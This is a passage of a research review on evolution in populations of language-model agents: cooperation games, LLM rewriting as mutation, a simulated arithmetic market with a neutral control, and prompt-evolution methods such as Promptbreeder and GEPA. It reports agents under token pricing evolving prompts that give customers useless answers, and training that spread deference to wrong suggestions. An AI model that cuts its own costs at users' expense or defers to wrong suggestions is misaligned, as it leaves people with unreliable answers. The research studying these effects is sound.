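| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reputation: partner's record | 0.32 | no test |
| Reputation: earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | no test |

On this scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Without any additional rule, the newer models defected almost every time, and selection removed the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection pushed cooperation close to the maximum, mainly because models that defected at the wrong moments or behaved erratically lost their share of the population. The same six models were used in every case, so the direction of selection depended on the rules. Which model wins also depends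 on the current mix of models. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-best payoff in the equal mix and the second-worst by the end.

GPT-4o is the only model tested in both *CoopEval* and the donor game, and it behaved quite differently in the two. In the donor game it was the stingiest model. In *CoopEval*, it was the only model that still cooperated without any rules, about half of the time in most games, and selection drove it out for that reason. Some of its explanations show that it recognised the better move and then randomised to stay unpredictable. A model's tendency to choose "cooperate" in a game with two options is evidently a poor guide to how much of its resources it will give away.

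The results on reputation are harder to reconcile with those of 2024. In the donor game, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when they could see further back along the chain of partners. In *CoopEval*, the additional records lowered cooperation. Models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet, which is close to the opposite of indirect reciprocity. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly. The two experiments also differ in models, games and wording, and the donor game gave its populations ten generations to copy what worked. Tewolde and colleagues could not apply replicator dynamics to reputation because the method starts from the payoff of one model against another, which is not defined when partners change constantly. None of these newer studies repeats the donor game with current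 models, so the evidence on whether agents can evolve indirect reciprocity still comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a design without a neutral control.

Other work suggests that the form of the reputation matters. Vallinder and Hughes had proposed letting agents gossip about each other, and Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where agents share open-ended messages about their partners' conduct. They report that it consistently improved indirect reciprocity and that the agents identified and shunned defectors. Models with stronger reasoning cooperated when the incentives favoured it, while chat models often cooperated even when the incentives did not. That fits the decline of GPT-4o in *CoopEval*, but Zhu and colleagues compared models without selecting among them.

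*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulates the survival of agents with four moral dispositions. The selfish type did badly in every setting. Universal cooperators and reciprocators had the most stable survival rates, and which type won depended on how hard it was to judge others. Universal cooperators had an advantage when judgement was difficult, because nobody could misread their behaviour and their reputation settled quickly. Willis and colleagues found the opposite in large anonymous groups, where players had no way to judge anyone.

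## What language models do to text and code when nothing is selected

Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the effect of selection from the effect of rewriting, because every run of their donor game included both. Several groups have measured the effect of rewriting alone, with small programs and with ordinary text, by having a language model repeatedly alter its own output without selection.

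The microbial counterpart is the mutation accumulation line, in which mutation alone usually changes the genome little. *The insect-killing bacterium Photorhabdus luminescens has the lowest mutation rate among bacteria* reports 72 single-letter substitutions in the 52 lines analysed, each taken through about 4,500 cell divisions, or one substitution for every 3,300 divisions. *Mutation Rates, Spectra, and Genome-Wide Distribution of Spontaneous Mutations* reports that even yeast cells with defective DNA repair gain only about one mutation per generation. Most of these were deletions in stretches where one letter repeats, but they fell at random across the genome. By contrast, a language model that rewrites a prompt alters nearly every copy, and it may alter all of them in the same direction.

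### Chains of rewritten programs

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models rewrite small programs for an agent that moves around a grid. The programming language has only 17 words. An agent can check whether a neighbouring cell is empty or holds a wall, a hazard or a resource, and it can turn, move forward or do nothing. Programs combine these steps with conditions and loops. The model received the current program, the rules of the language and an instruction such as "Generate a modified version of the program", and returned one new version. If the new version broke the rules, the model tried again. Otherwise the new version replaced its parent, however badly it performed, and the chain continued until it had 300 accepted mutations.

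The program chains are in one respect a cleaner control than a mutation accumulation line, because each parent has exactly one offspring. In a mutation accumulation line, cells still compete between one random pick and the next, and in *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators* this competition selected against the highest mutation rates. The only filter in the program chains is the check for valid code, which corresponds to the death of cells with lethal mutations.

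Gurkan and colleagues counted the distinct programs and the distinct skeletons in each chain. A skeleton is a program with every action, direction, test and logical word replaced by a placeholder, which leaves only the arrangement of steps, conditions and loops. For example, "If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard on the right, move forward, otherwise turn right" are different programs with the same skeleton.

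The main experiment used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87 per cent of the 150 chains the model visited fewer than 20 skeletons, so over 93 per cent of mutations led to a skeleton the chain had already visited. In 71 per cent of chains it produced fewer than 100 distinct programs. Gurkan and colleagues also ran 150 chains with a classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code. Those chains visited about 270 programs and 143 skeletons each, so the small language did not cause the model's limited variety.

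They then repeated four of the instructions 30 times each, always from the medium-sized starting program.

| Instruction or operator | Distinct programs in 300 steps | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
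| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random replacement of code (three starting programs) | about 270 | about 143 |

A model told to make a small mutation can be expected to leave the skeleton alone, so the 1.7 skeletons are less remarkable than they look. The 52 programs are more informative, because a chain could have stayed inside the skeleton of the medium program for all 300 steps without repeating itself. By a simple count of the options at each position, there are more than 360 million ways to fill in that skeleton.

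Gurkan and colleagues consider the effect of a prompt's wording hard to predict. For example, they note that five instructions asking for slight, minor or small changes each led to only four programs from the smallest starting program, while "minor but meaningful" changes led to 41. But that starting program is a single command to move forward, which leaves very few slight changes to make. From the largest starting program the order is reversed. "Minor but meaningful" led to 119 programs, and the other five led to between 155 and 241. Their full results also show a fairly clear pattern. Only five of the 50 instructions led to at least 20 skeletons from all three starting programs. Four of these contain the word "exploratory", "creative" or "creatively", and the fifth asks for "structural changes". Instructions with no hint about the size of the change did not do well. For example, "Generate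 a modified version of the program" led to between 9 and 17 skeletons.

The starting program affects the number of programs found more than Gurkan and colleagues suggest. The median chain found 37 programs from the smallest start, about 40 from the medium one and 150 from the largest. A longer program has more places where the model can swap one word for another, so the extra programs mostly share a few skeletons.

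The differences between models were just as large. Seven models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, each ran one chain with each of the four instructions in the table. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six distinct programs and a single skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 distinct programs, never repeating one, and up to 225 skeletons, more than random replacement usually reached. Both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite explored more with reasoning than without. With only one chain per model and instruction, the exact ranking is uncertain, but a gap between 6 and 301 is unlikely to be luck. Repetition is therefore common among language models used as mutation operators, but some avoid it entirely.

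It is harder to say how much the restricted language contributes. Models have seen far more Python than this language in training, and may know more ways to write a program in it. A richer language also lets a model rename things or add helper functions, which would raise the count of distinct programs without necessarily changing what they do. Gurkan and colleagues leave this question open and did not examine behaviour. Two programs with the same skeleton can act very differently, since one may turn towards a hazard where the other turns away. Similarly, replacing "always" with "never" in a system prompt reverses the instruction but keeps the structure. Repeated code is also a practical problem in evolutionary search, and several systems add mechanisms to keep their programs diverse.

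### Attractors and short cycles

An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, that a repeated process approaches from many starting points and then tends not to leave. The program chains usually found new programs quickly for the first 50 to 100 steps and rarely afterwards. In one chain that Gurkan and colleagues trace in detail, the model soon began to alternate between two programs and did so for most of the 300 steps. The model sees only the current program, so if the most obvious small change to program A gives program B, and the most obvious small change to B gives A, it has no way to detect the repetition. Other chains stayed in one region for dozens of steps and then jumped to another, so a chain that looks settled may still move.

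Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found similar cycles in text. They had models paraphrase sentences for 15 rounds and compared each version with the one two rounds earlier. The average similarity was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B, where 1 means identical. The cycles persisted when they switched at random between four prompts or alternated between four models. However, their procedure did involve selection, because in each round the model wrote ten candidates and kept only the most probable one for the next round.

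Without that choice, the text varies much more. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models repeatedly rephrase 450 sentences. The chains soon fell into short loops when the models always took the most probable next piece of text, but mostly did not with random sampling. In runs of 500 steps with GPT-4o mini, between 66 and 76 per cent of chains, depending on the source of the sentences, were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps. Only 5 to 11 per cent had shrunk to three or fewer sentences. Longer sentences tended to allow more variants, as longer programs did. But Geng and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a new sentence, which is closer to counting programs than to counting skeletons. Even in these chains, the model kept returning to a core of about ten sentences.

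All these counts compare a chain with its own past. They show that a model often stops exploring, but not whether independent chains converge, which is what matters for comparing replicates.

### Texts that drift towards an equilibrium

The first experiments on whole populations were mostly demonstrations. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024), ten agents wrote stories, read their neighbours' stories and wrote new ones, for ten generations. Over time, the stories in each generation became more alike and less like those of the first, though no agent dropped out. This happened fastest when every agent read every other agent's story. The experimenters measured only how similar the wording was, in five runs per condition. Combining several stories also makes a population more uniform, even if the model has no preference for any kind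 of story, so the design can't isolate the effect of rewriting.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) did this better with a simpler design in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They used chains in which each agent receives one text from its predecessor and passes one on. The chains started from 20 human texts (scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments), and the agents were told to rephrase the text, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. For each of six models and each task, they ran five chains of 50 steps from every starting text, or 100 chains in total. Automatic measures scored each text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty (roughly, the years of schooling a reader needs) and length.

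One of the initial texts is an angry message calling a former acquaintance an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had continued it 50 times, the text was a tribute to a dead friend whose kindness would live on. After 50 rounds of rephrasing, it still ended a friendship, but politely. In general, toxicity fell to nearly zero very quickly. Positivity changed little when the agents rephrased texts and much more in the other two tasks. On average, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral 8x7B lengthened them.

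To estimate where a chain is heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 100 chains for each model and task:

final value = I + s × initial value

Here I is the intercept of the line and s is its slope. If s is 0, the final value does not depend on the initial text. If s is 1 and I is 0, the chain keeps its initial value. The attractor's position L is the value at which the line predicts no change, so L = I + sL and L = I/(1 − s). Its strength is 1 − s, the share of the distance to L that a chain covers in 50 steps.

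Suppose three texts start with positivity scores of −0.6, 0 and 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1, and end at 0.30, 0.36 and 0.54 after 50 steps. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of 0.4, so the position is 0.4/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5 and the strength is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For a text that starts at −0.6, the line predicts a score of 0.28 after 50 steps. Applying the line again gives 0.456 after 100 steps and about 0.49 after 150. Each application reduces the distance to 0.5 to a fifth of what it was.

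With this method, Perez and colleagues found stronger attractors for toxicity than for the other three properties, and stronger ones when the agents continued a text than when they rephrased it. They checked the method by estimating the attractors' positions from the first ten steps and comparing these with the texts after 50. But the line can hide separate clusters, and positivity in the Llama 3 chains ended up in two. If half of all chains ended at −0.9 and half at 0.9 regardless of how they began, the line would be flat, and the method would report a perfect attractor at 0, where no chain ends. The models are also old, so the specific positions probably don't apply to current ones.

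Early behaviour was a poor guide to later behaviour. When agents wrote new texts inspired by the old ones, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's texts were much less toxic. In chains that alternated between two models, the attractor was often but not always between the attractors of the two models alone.

### Parallel change without selection

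Microbiologists treat parallel change as evidence of selection because chance makes replicate populations diverge. Chance also makes replicate bodies of text diverge if the copying has no bias. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses a body of text in which words are replaced by random draws from the current text. The expected share of a word with no advantage stays the same, but its actual share changes at random until the word disappears or takes over. As with the attitudes in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, its chance of taking over equals its initial share, so a word that starts at 30 per cent would take over in about three runs out of ten.

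If ten replicates all change in the same direction, drift is an unlikely explanation. In bacteria, selection is then the main candidate, because mutations are rare and scattered. In a population of agents, the mutation operator is an equally good candidate, because the same model rewrites every copy in every replicate. In the telephone chains, for example, texts that started with very different levels of toxicity all ended up with levels close to zero, without any selection for politeness.

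A similar convergence occurs when models, rather than texts, change from one generation to the next. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) examines model collapse, the loss of variety when models learn from text that earlier models produced. A measure of the difference between the outputs of five independent runs fell from 0.042 to 0.019 over ten generations. Filtering the text for quality, a form of selection, slowed the convergence, so more agreement between replicates was a sign of less selection in that experiment.

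These experiments also weaken the test adapted from Lenski's group, which treats the same behaviour appearing in different words across independent runs as a sign of selection. A language model's bias can produce this pattern without selection, because it can act on the tone or structure of a text while the wording varies. Hostile comments can turn friendly in many different phrasings, and a model can write dozens of programs with the same skeleton. The test can still expose a stock phrase that the model inserts everywhere, but passing it is only weak evidence of selection.

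How much the bias matters also depends on the strength of selection. In the example above, rewriting covers 80 per cent of the distance to the attractor in 50 steps, or about 3.2 per cent per step if every step has the same effect. If selection also raises average positivity by 0.01 in each generation, the two effects balance at 0.81, about 0.3 above the attractor. Given enough generations, all replicates that start at 0 would reach 0.81 with this selection and 0.5 without it. With equally strong selection for negative texts, they would end at 0.19, so positivity would increase in every replicate even though selection opposed it.

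A change is better evidence of selection when it goes against the direction the model takes without selection. In the donor game, falling donations with Claude would have been more informative than rising ones, because Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors. When selection and rewriting push the same way, only a neutral control, like the one in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, can separate their effects. The control needs the same model and instruction as the selected runs. In the program chains, asking for "exploratory modifications" instead of "a small mutation" raised the average number of skeletons from 1.7 to 140.

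## A simulated market with a neutral control

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, by Charlie Pilgrim and three colleagues, comes closer to the microbial model than the donor game does. It has replicate populations, a human-readable heritable unit, and a condition with copying and rewriting but no selection. The environment is about as simple as Lenski's flasks. Agents earn money by doing arithmetic, and those that run out are removed.

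Each population has 20 agents that run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts. A run lasts 25 rounds. In each round the agents work on arithmetic with five-digit terms, and the market credits or debits their accounts under a fixed rule. When an agent goes bankrupt, the experimenters replace it with a new agent whose prompt is the language model's rewrite of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each of three market conditions ten times.

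The agents aren't given the payment rule, get no feedback on their answers and have no memory. The model that rewrites the prompts isn't given the rule either. An agent therefore behaves the same way in round 20 as in round 5, apart from sampling randomness, and the population can change only when one prompt replaces another. This removes two difficulties of the donor game, where agents were given the selection rule and adjusted to newcomers. As in Luria and Delbrück's bacteria, new variants arise without information about what the environment rewards.

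Others have used bankruptcy to select prompts that do better on a task. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to act and pay one another, and new variants come from the prompts of rich agents. A population built on a small Llama model improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. The replacement for a bankrupt agent may carry an amended prompt meant to correct that agent's failure, so mutation is partly informed. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately excluded such information.

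### Three ways of paying

In the accuracy condition, the market pays agents for correct answers and fines them for wrong ones, regardless of how much they write. The fine is four times the payment, so that an agent breaks even when 80 per cent of its answers are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 unit, an agent that is right 37 per cent of the time, the average in the first round, loses 0.63 × 4 − 0.37 = 2.15 units per question on average. An agent that is right 94 per cent of the time gains 0.94 − 0.06 × 4 = 0.70 units.

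In the token condition, the market charges agents for tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time, and does not fine them for wrong answers. An agent breaks even at 100 tokens a round. An agent that writes out a long calculation will go bankrupt even if it is always right, while one that replies at once with a wrong number will make a profit.

In the neutral condition, the market prices neither accuracy nor tokens, so a prompt doesn't affect which agents disappear or which ones the experimenters copy. Copying and rewriting continue as before. Gurkan and colleagues built their program chains on the same principle, which they took from earlier work on evolving programs.

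| | Accuracy condition | Token condition | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the market prices | Correct and wrong answers | Tokens | Neither |
| Break-even point | 80% correct | 100 tokens a round | None |
| Accuracy, start to end | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Founders with surviving descendants | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of final agents from the leading founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |

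The figures are means over the ten runs. A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if there were no real tendency to change. For the fall in accuracy in the token condition, it is 0.016 in the paper's text and 0.020 in its table of tests, a discrepancy that makes no practical difference. For the rise in the neutral condition, it is 0.039, which becomes 0.117 after the Holm correction for running several tests, so the rise is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

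The prompts show how token use ended high in the accuracy condition and low in the token condition. In the accuracy condition they came to include "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". In the token condition they included "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory". Pilgrim and colleagues picked these fragments as illustrations, so the fragments don't show how common each instruction was. But a reader can see the heritable trait directly in the prompts, whereas a microbiologist who finds a mutation in a bacterial genome still has to work out what it does.

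### Why accuracy collapsed when only tokens had a price

No agent in the token condition earned anything by being wrong, but accuracy fell because it was tied to token use, which the market priced. Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Selection for short answers therefore removed the prompts that led to correct ones, an effect known as a correlated response.

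The Price equation shows how large the effect should be. Let x be an agent's token use and z its accuracy, and suppose that the number of copies w depends on token use alone, falling along a straight line, w = a − bx. Then Cov(w, z) = −b Cov(x, z), so selection changes accuracy even though accuracy does not appear in the formula for w. If σ stands for the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely a trait varies in the population, and r for the correlation, then the changes due to selection are related by

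Δz̄/σ_z = r × Δx̄/σ_x

With a correlation of r = 0.82 between token use and accuracy, selection that lowers mean token use by one standard deviation lowers mean accuracy by 0.82 standard deviations. If r were zero, accuracy would change only through drift and rewriting. The formula applies to one step at a time, because selection reduces variation and can change the correlation. It also assumes that copies inherit both traits in full, but part of any agent's accuracy is luck.

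The correlation exists because a language model can use intermediate results when it writes out a calculation, but not when it has to answer at once. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested immediate answers in *Close enough?* by giving five small models 16,991 multiplications and allowing at most ten new tokens for each answer. The model they analysed most closely, Qwen3.5-2B, got 66.6 per cent right when neither number had more than two digits, and 26.5 per cent when both had three. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent on average, so someone who didn't redo the calculation would hardly notice the errors.

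Larger models face the same difficulty. According to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models with little or no reasoning did very poorly at multiplication and division, and improved only when they could use 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. But all the models did excellently at addition. A market that charged for tokens but included only simple sums would probably have produced agents that answered correctly without writing out their reasoning. The correlation of 0.82 therefore describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 on these questions, and it could be much weaker on others.

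Experiments on training a single model show the same dependence on circumstances. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more probable. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat the possible answers as a population and the change in an answer's probability as its number of copies, and recover the Price equation. They trained a small Qwen model on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned an option that another person had suggested, and only correct answers earned a reward.

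When the suggestion was right in at least half of the training questions, the models later followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test. They did not when it was right in only 10 or 25 per cent of questions, or when there was no suggestion. With four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, so agreeing with it brings no extra reward. The reward rule was the same in every condition, but deference spread only where it was correlated with being correct. In all three runs of each condition, the Price equation's estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change.

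Unlike this kind of training, the token market has a variable that can reach a floor. Once a prompt makes an agent reply with a bare number, there are hardly any tokens left to save, so selection has nothing more to act on and accuracy stops falling. An accuracy of 10 per cent is probably close to what the model can do on these questions without any working, and if so, a longer run would not have lowered it much further.

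Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result with the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks predicted, since the agents keep their own costs low and leave their customers with useless answers. The behaviour is selfish in his broad sense of the word, but the prompts spread because customers in this market pay for wrong answers. In the accuracy condition, the same procedure made agents more useful.

### What the neutral condition settles

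The neutral runs strongly support the conclusion that selection lowered accuracy in the token condition. Accuracy there fell by 27 points to 10 per cent, while the same model with the same rewriting instruction raised it to 67 per cent when nothing was selected. The rewriting therefore did not push towards silence in general. Drift does not explain the fall either, because it held over ten independent runs. If rewriting alone tended to raise accuracy, selection had to overcome that trend.

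The accuracy condition is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose by 57 points in this condition and by 29 in the neutral runs. Subtracting the neutral rise leaves 28 points, about half, as the effect of selection. Treating the neutral rise as zero because it isn't significant would attribute all 57 points to selection. With only ten runs, the lack of significance is little help in deciding which estimate is right.

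If the p-value of 0.039 came from an ordinary t-test on ten changes, the standard error of the mean rise would be about 12 points and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 56 points. Rewriting could therefore contribute anything from almost nothing to nearly the whole rise in the accuracy condition. Twenty runs with the same average and scatter would give a p-value of about 0.003, which would still be significant after the correction, so the question would take few runs to settle. It matters because a model that makes prompts more careful whenever it rewrites them would make a population more accurate without any market.

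The same problem is sharper for token use. Agents in the accuracy condition wrote more as the runs went on, but the comparison with the neutral runs does not show that selection for accuracy increased token use through the correlation between the two traits. A model that rewrites prompts to be more thorough would also lengthen the answers. Only the token condition provides evidence that selection on one trait changes the other.

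Subtracting even a precise neutral result from the market result would not reliably isolate the effect of selection. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so two influences that each add 29 points from a low start will add less than 58 together if the first has already brought the population near the top. Each copy is also rewritten once, so a condition with more bankruptcies has more rewrites. If the neutral and market runs replaced agents at different rates, they also had different amounts of mutation.

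Neutral runs also measure the mutation operator's bias only around the prompts that arise in them. A model asked to rewrite "You are a silent calculator" may well make it even more emphatic about silence, though the same model makes an ordinary prompt more thorough. Rewriting would then have reinforced the trend in the token condition once silent prompts had become common, and the neutral runs would not have shown this effect. One could test this by continuing to copy and rewrite the final prompts from the token condition, with parents picked at random. If accuracy recovered, the operator's bias would be the same everywhere. If it stayed low or fell further, the bias would depend on the prompt. The result would also show whether a harmful trait persists after the pressure that produced it has gone.

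The Price equation separates the two effects more directly, and Soubki and colleagues show that it works in training. They estimated the selection term from the covariance at each step instead of comparing trained models with a control. Over steps of training on word problems, the predicted changes in 15 internal features of a model correlated at 0.98 with the measured ones. Their task was easier in one respect, because an answer that defers to a wrong suggestion remains deferential whatever happens to the model, so the transmission term is zero. In the market it is not zero, because a rewritten prompt may be better or worse than its parent. An experimenter could still calculate both terms and add them up by recording each prompt's accuracy, the number of copies it left and the accuracy of every copy. Since a prompt is text, anyone can run it again on more questions to estimate its accuracy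 better. Pilgrim and colleagues have published their data, transcripts and evolved prompts, so this analysis may not need a new experiment.

### How much evolution fits into 25 rounds

Each round replaced only a small part of the population, so a generation took many rounds. Pilgrim and colleagues report averages of 0.74 and 1.99 replacements a round in different conditions. Over 25 rounds, that is 18.5 and about 50 replacements, or 0.9 and 2.5 for each of the 20 places in the population. A typical prompt at the end of a run had therefore been rewritten roughly once in the slower condition and two or three times in the faster one. If each bankruptcy were equally likely to occur in any place, about 39 per cent of places would still hold their original agent at the end of the slower run, and 8 per cent at the end of the faster one.

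Microbes often need 200 generations or more to respond to selection. Selection worked much faster in the market because only the top quarter of agents could be copied, and because a single rewriting can replace a whole instruction, while a bacterial mutation typically changes one letter of DNA. Selection could also act from the start on any differences in token use and accuracy among the first 20 prompts, without waiting for new differences to arise.

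Ancestry suggests that sorting played a large part. In the token condition, an average of only 1.3 founders still had descendants at the end, and in eight of the ten runs all 20 final agents descended from one founder. This never happened in the neutral condition. Chance alone also removes founders. With 20 agents and random replacement, about ten founders would still have descendants after 18.5 replacements and about six after 50. These estimates are close enough to the neutral average of 6.7 to be credible, and both are far above 1.3. The accuracy condition's average of 5.1 is below both estimates, but only slightly below the second if its turnover was near 50 replacements. Ancestry is therefore clear evidence of selection in the token condition and weaker evidence in the accuracy condition.

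Other habits in a successful founder's prompt would spread with it, and these habits would differ from run to run. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only accuracy and token use, so we can't tell from the experiment how much else changed. The fall in accuracy is not this kind of accident, because it appeared across independent runs and follows from the correlation.

A run this short can show the direction and approximate size of the first response, but not where the populations would settle. In the neutral condition, for example, accuracy was 67 per cent after only a few rewritings. If turnover there lay between the two reported rates, each rewriting added between 12 and 31 points, and 25 rounds are too few to show whether accuracy would keep rising, level off or fall. The experiment also cannot show whether selection would build complicated strategies out of several changes that each help only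 when the others are present. The market chose among prompts that a capable model could write at once.

### One model, one task and a pilot

Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as an example of one set of sufficient conditions for AI evolution, and most of its limits follow from that aim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only model used for the agents and for the rewriting. This is a serious restriction because models behaved so differently as mutation operators in the program chains of Gurkan and colleagues. A less inventive rewriter would produce fewer variants for selection to act on, and one with the opposite bias might hold accuracy down even in a market that rewards it.

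Pilgrim and colleagues also chose the single task to show a response. In a pilot, first-round accuracy on five-digit arithmetic was close to 50 per cent, which left room to move in both directions. The main experiment began at 37 per cent, with somewhat less room to fall. They also used the pilot to calibrate the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds, though they say that adaptation took little tuning. The p-values do not account for these choices. They show that the results would probably recur under the same settings, but not how often a population of agents would adapt under arbitrary settings.

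The two markets differ in both fines and token charges, and the authors don't claim to have isolated the effect of either. They suggest that the next experiment be a market that prices both accuracy and tokens. This would be more informative than either extreme because the outcome would depend on the relative prices. With a small charge per token, agents should keep their working and cut the padding. With a large one, a wrong answer may be cheaper than the calculation needed to avoid it, and the population might split into careful and careless types or move to one of them. Knowing the correlation between the two traits isn't enough to predict the price at which that happens.

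The agents don't trade, communicate or set prices, and the only connection between them is the choice of prompts to copy. Pilgrim and colleagues excluded interaction deliberately, so that nobody could attribute the results to strategy or collusion. An agent's profit therefore doesn't depend on what the others do, which avoids the donor game's conflict between an agent's own rank and its group's average. However, the population cannot evolve any behaviour that needs another party. An agent can be useless to its customers, but it has no rival to undercut and no buyer to mislead, which are the situations in which other researchers have looked for deception.

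## Evolving prompts against a benchmark

Pilgrim and colleagues wanted to isolate selection, so they hid the market's payment rule from the model that rewrote their prompts. Most people who evolve prompts instead want a model to score higher on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, and they use any information that helps. They choose the tasks, the score and the rule for picking parents, much as a farmer chooses to breed from the cows that give the most milk.

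### Promptbreeder and inherited mutation instructions

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, built at Google DeepMind. Each of the 50 members of its population usually consists of two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model receives the task-prompts along with a question. The mutation-prompt is an instruction for rewriting the task-prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." Offspring inherit both kinds of prompt.

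To create the first generation, the system joins a description of the problem to a random mutation-prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step", and the model continues the text. The system then pairs members at random and tests each on 100 randomly drawn training questions. A mutated copy of the winner replaces the loser. A run typically lasts 20 to 30 generations.

For each copy, the system picks one of nine mutation operators at random. The standard one gives the model the mutation-prompt followed by the parent's task-prompt. Another leaves out the parent's task-prompt and asks the model for a new hint about the problem. A third shows the model a correct solution and asks which instruction could have led to it. Fernando and colleagues call this operator "Lamarckian", after the idea that organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives. Two others have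 the model write a new mutation-prompt, then immediately apply it to the task-prompt.

Tournaments score only the task-prompts. A mutation-prompt spreads when the task-prompts paired with it win, so mutation-prompts that tend to produce good task-prompts are favored. Bacterial genes that raise the mutation rate spread in a similar way, together with the beneficial mutations they cause. Fernando and colleagues note that their system develops new ways of generating mutants but not of evaluating them.

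With Google's PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder reached 83.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The best prompt from another optimiser, OPRO, reached 80.2 per cent, and a carefully designed human prompt reached 60.5. Promptbreeder's prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". On hate speech classification, two long evolved prompts scored 89 per cent, against 80 for a one-line instruction.

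Chance plays a large part in such a tournament. If two prompts have true accuracies of 83 and 80 per cent and each is tested on a separate set of 100 questions, the better one wins only about 70 per cent of the time. Selection can still work over many generations, but not all of the improvement depends on it. When Fernando and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that the most valuable was the initial rewording of the problem description, which happens before any tournament.

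### EvoPrompt

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the mutation instructions fixed and borrows two standard evolutionary algorithms. Its genetic algorithm draws two parent prompts with probabilities proportional to their scores, and GPT-3.5 combines them and alters the result. Once there are as many new prompts as old ones, the better half of the combined population is kept. In its version of differential evolution, GPT-3.5 finds the differences between two random prompts, changes those parts, and merges them with the best prompt so far and with the prompt being revised. The result replaces the prompt being revised if it scores higher.

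They tested the prompts on seven text classification tasks with Alpaca 7B, a small and now long-outdated model. Averaging the scores in their table gives 69.7 per cent for hand-written prompts (they report 71.07), 76.3 for the genetic algorithm and 77.1 for differential evolution. About three quarters of differential evolution's gain over the hand-written prompts comes from two of the seven tasks. On one of these, classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the hand-written prompt did no better than chance.

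The most useful comparison is with APE, an earlier method that generates many prompts, keeps the best and resamples variants of them. Guo and colleagues ran it with a population of the same size, and it averaged 73.7. Much of the gain over hand-written prompts can therefore be achieved by generating many prompts and keeping the best, without elaborate crossover or mutation.

Guo and colleagues also tried drawing parents at random. On two tasks the average score was 47.50, against 48.17 with parents drawn in proportion to their scores. Both versions kept only the better half of the prompts, so the small difference doesn't show that selection is unimportant. Drawing in proportion to scores is also very weak selection. If ten prompts score between 45 and 50 per cent at even intervals, the best has a 10.5 per cent chance of becoming a parent in each draw and the worst has a 9.5 per cent chance.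 Nearly all the selection in this algorithm happens at the survival step.

### GEPA

Promptbreeder rarely gives its rewriting model feedback about what went wrong. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes this feedback central to its method. GEPA evolves the prompts of a system that may contain several language model steps, each with its own prompt. It starts from a single version of the system and divides the training tasks into a learning set and a scoring set.

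In each round, GEPA picks a parent and runs it on three learning tasks. A language model reads the execution traces (the inputs, the reasoning and any tool outputs), the scores, and written feedback, such as a list of documents the system failed to find. It uses these to write a new version of one prompt. If the new version scores higher than its parent on the same three tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on the whole scoring set. When the budget runs out, GEPA selects the version with the highest average on the scoring set.

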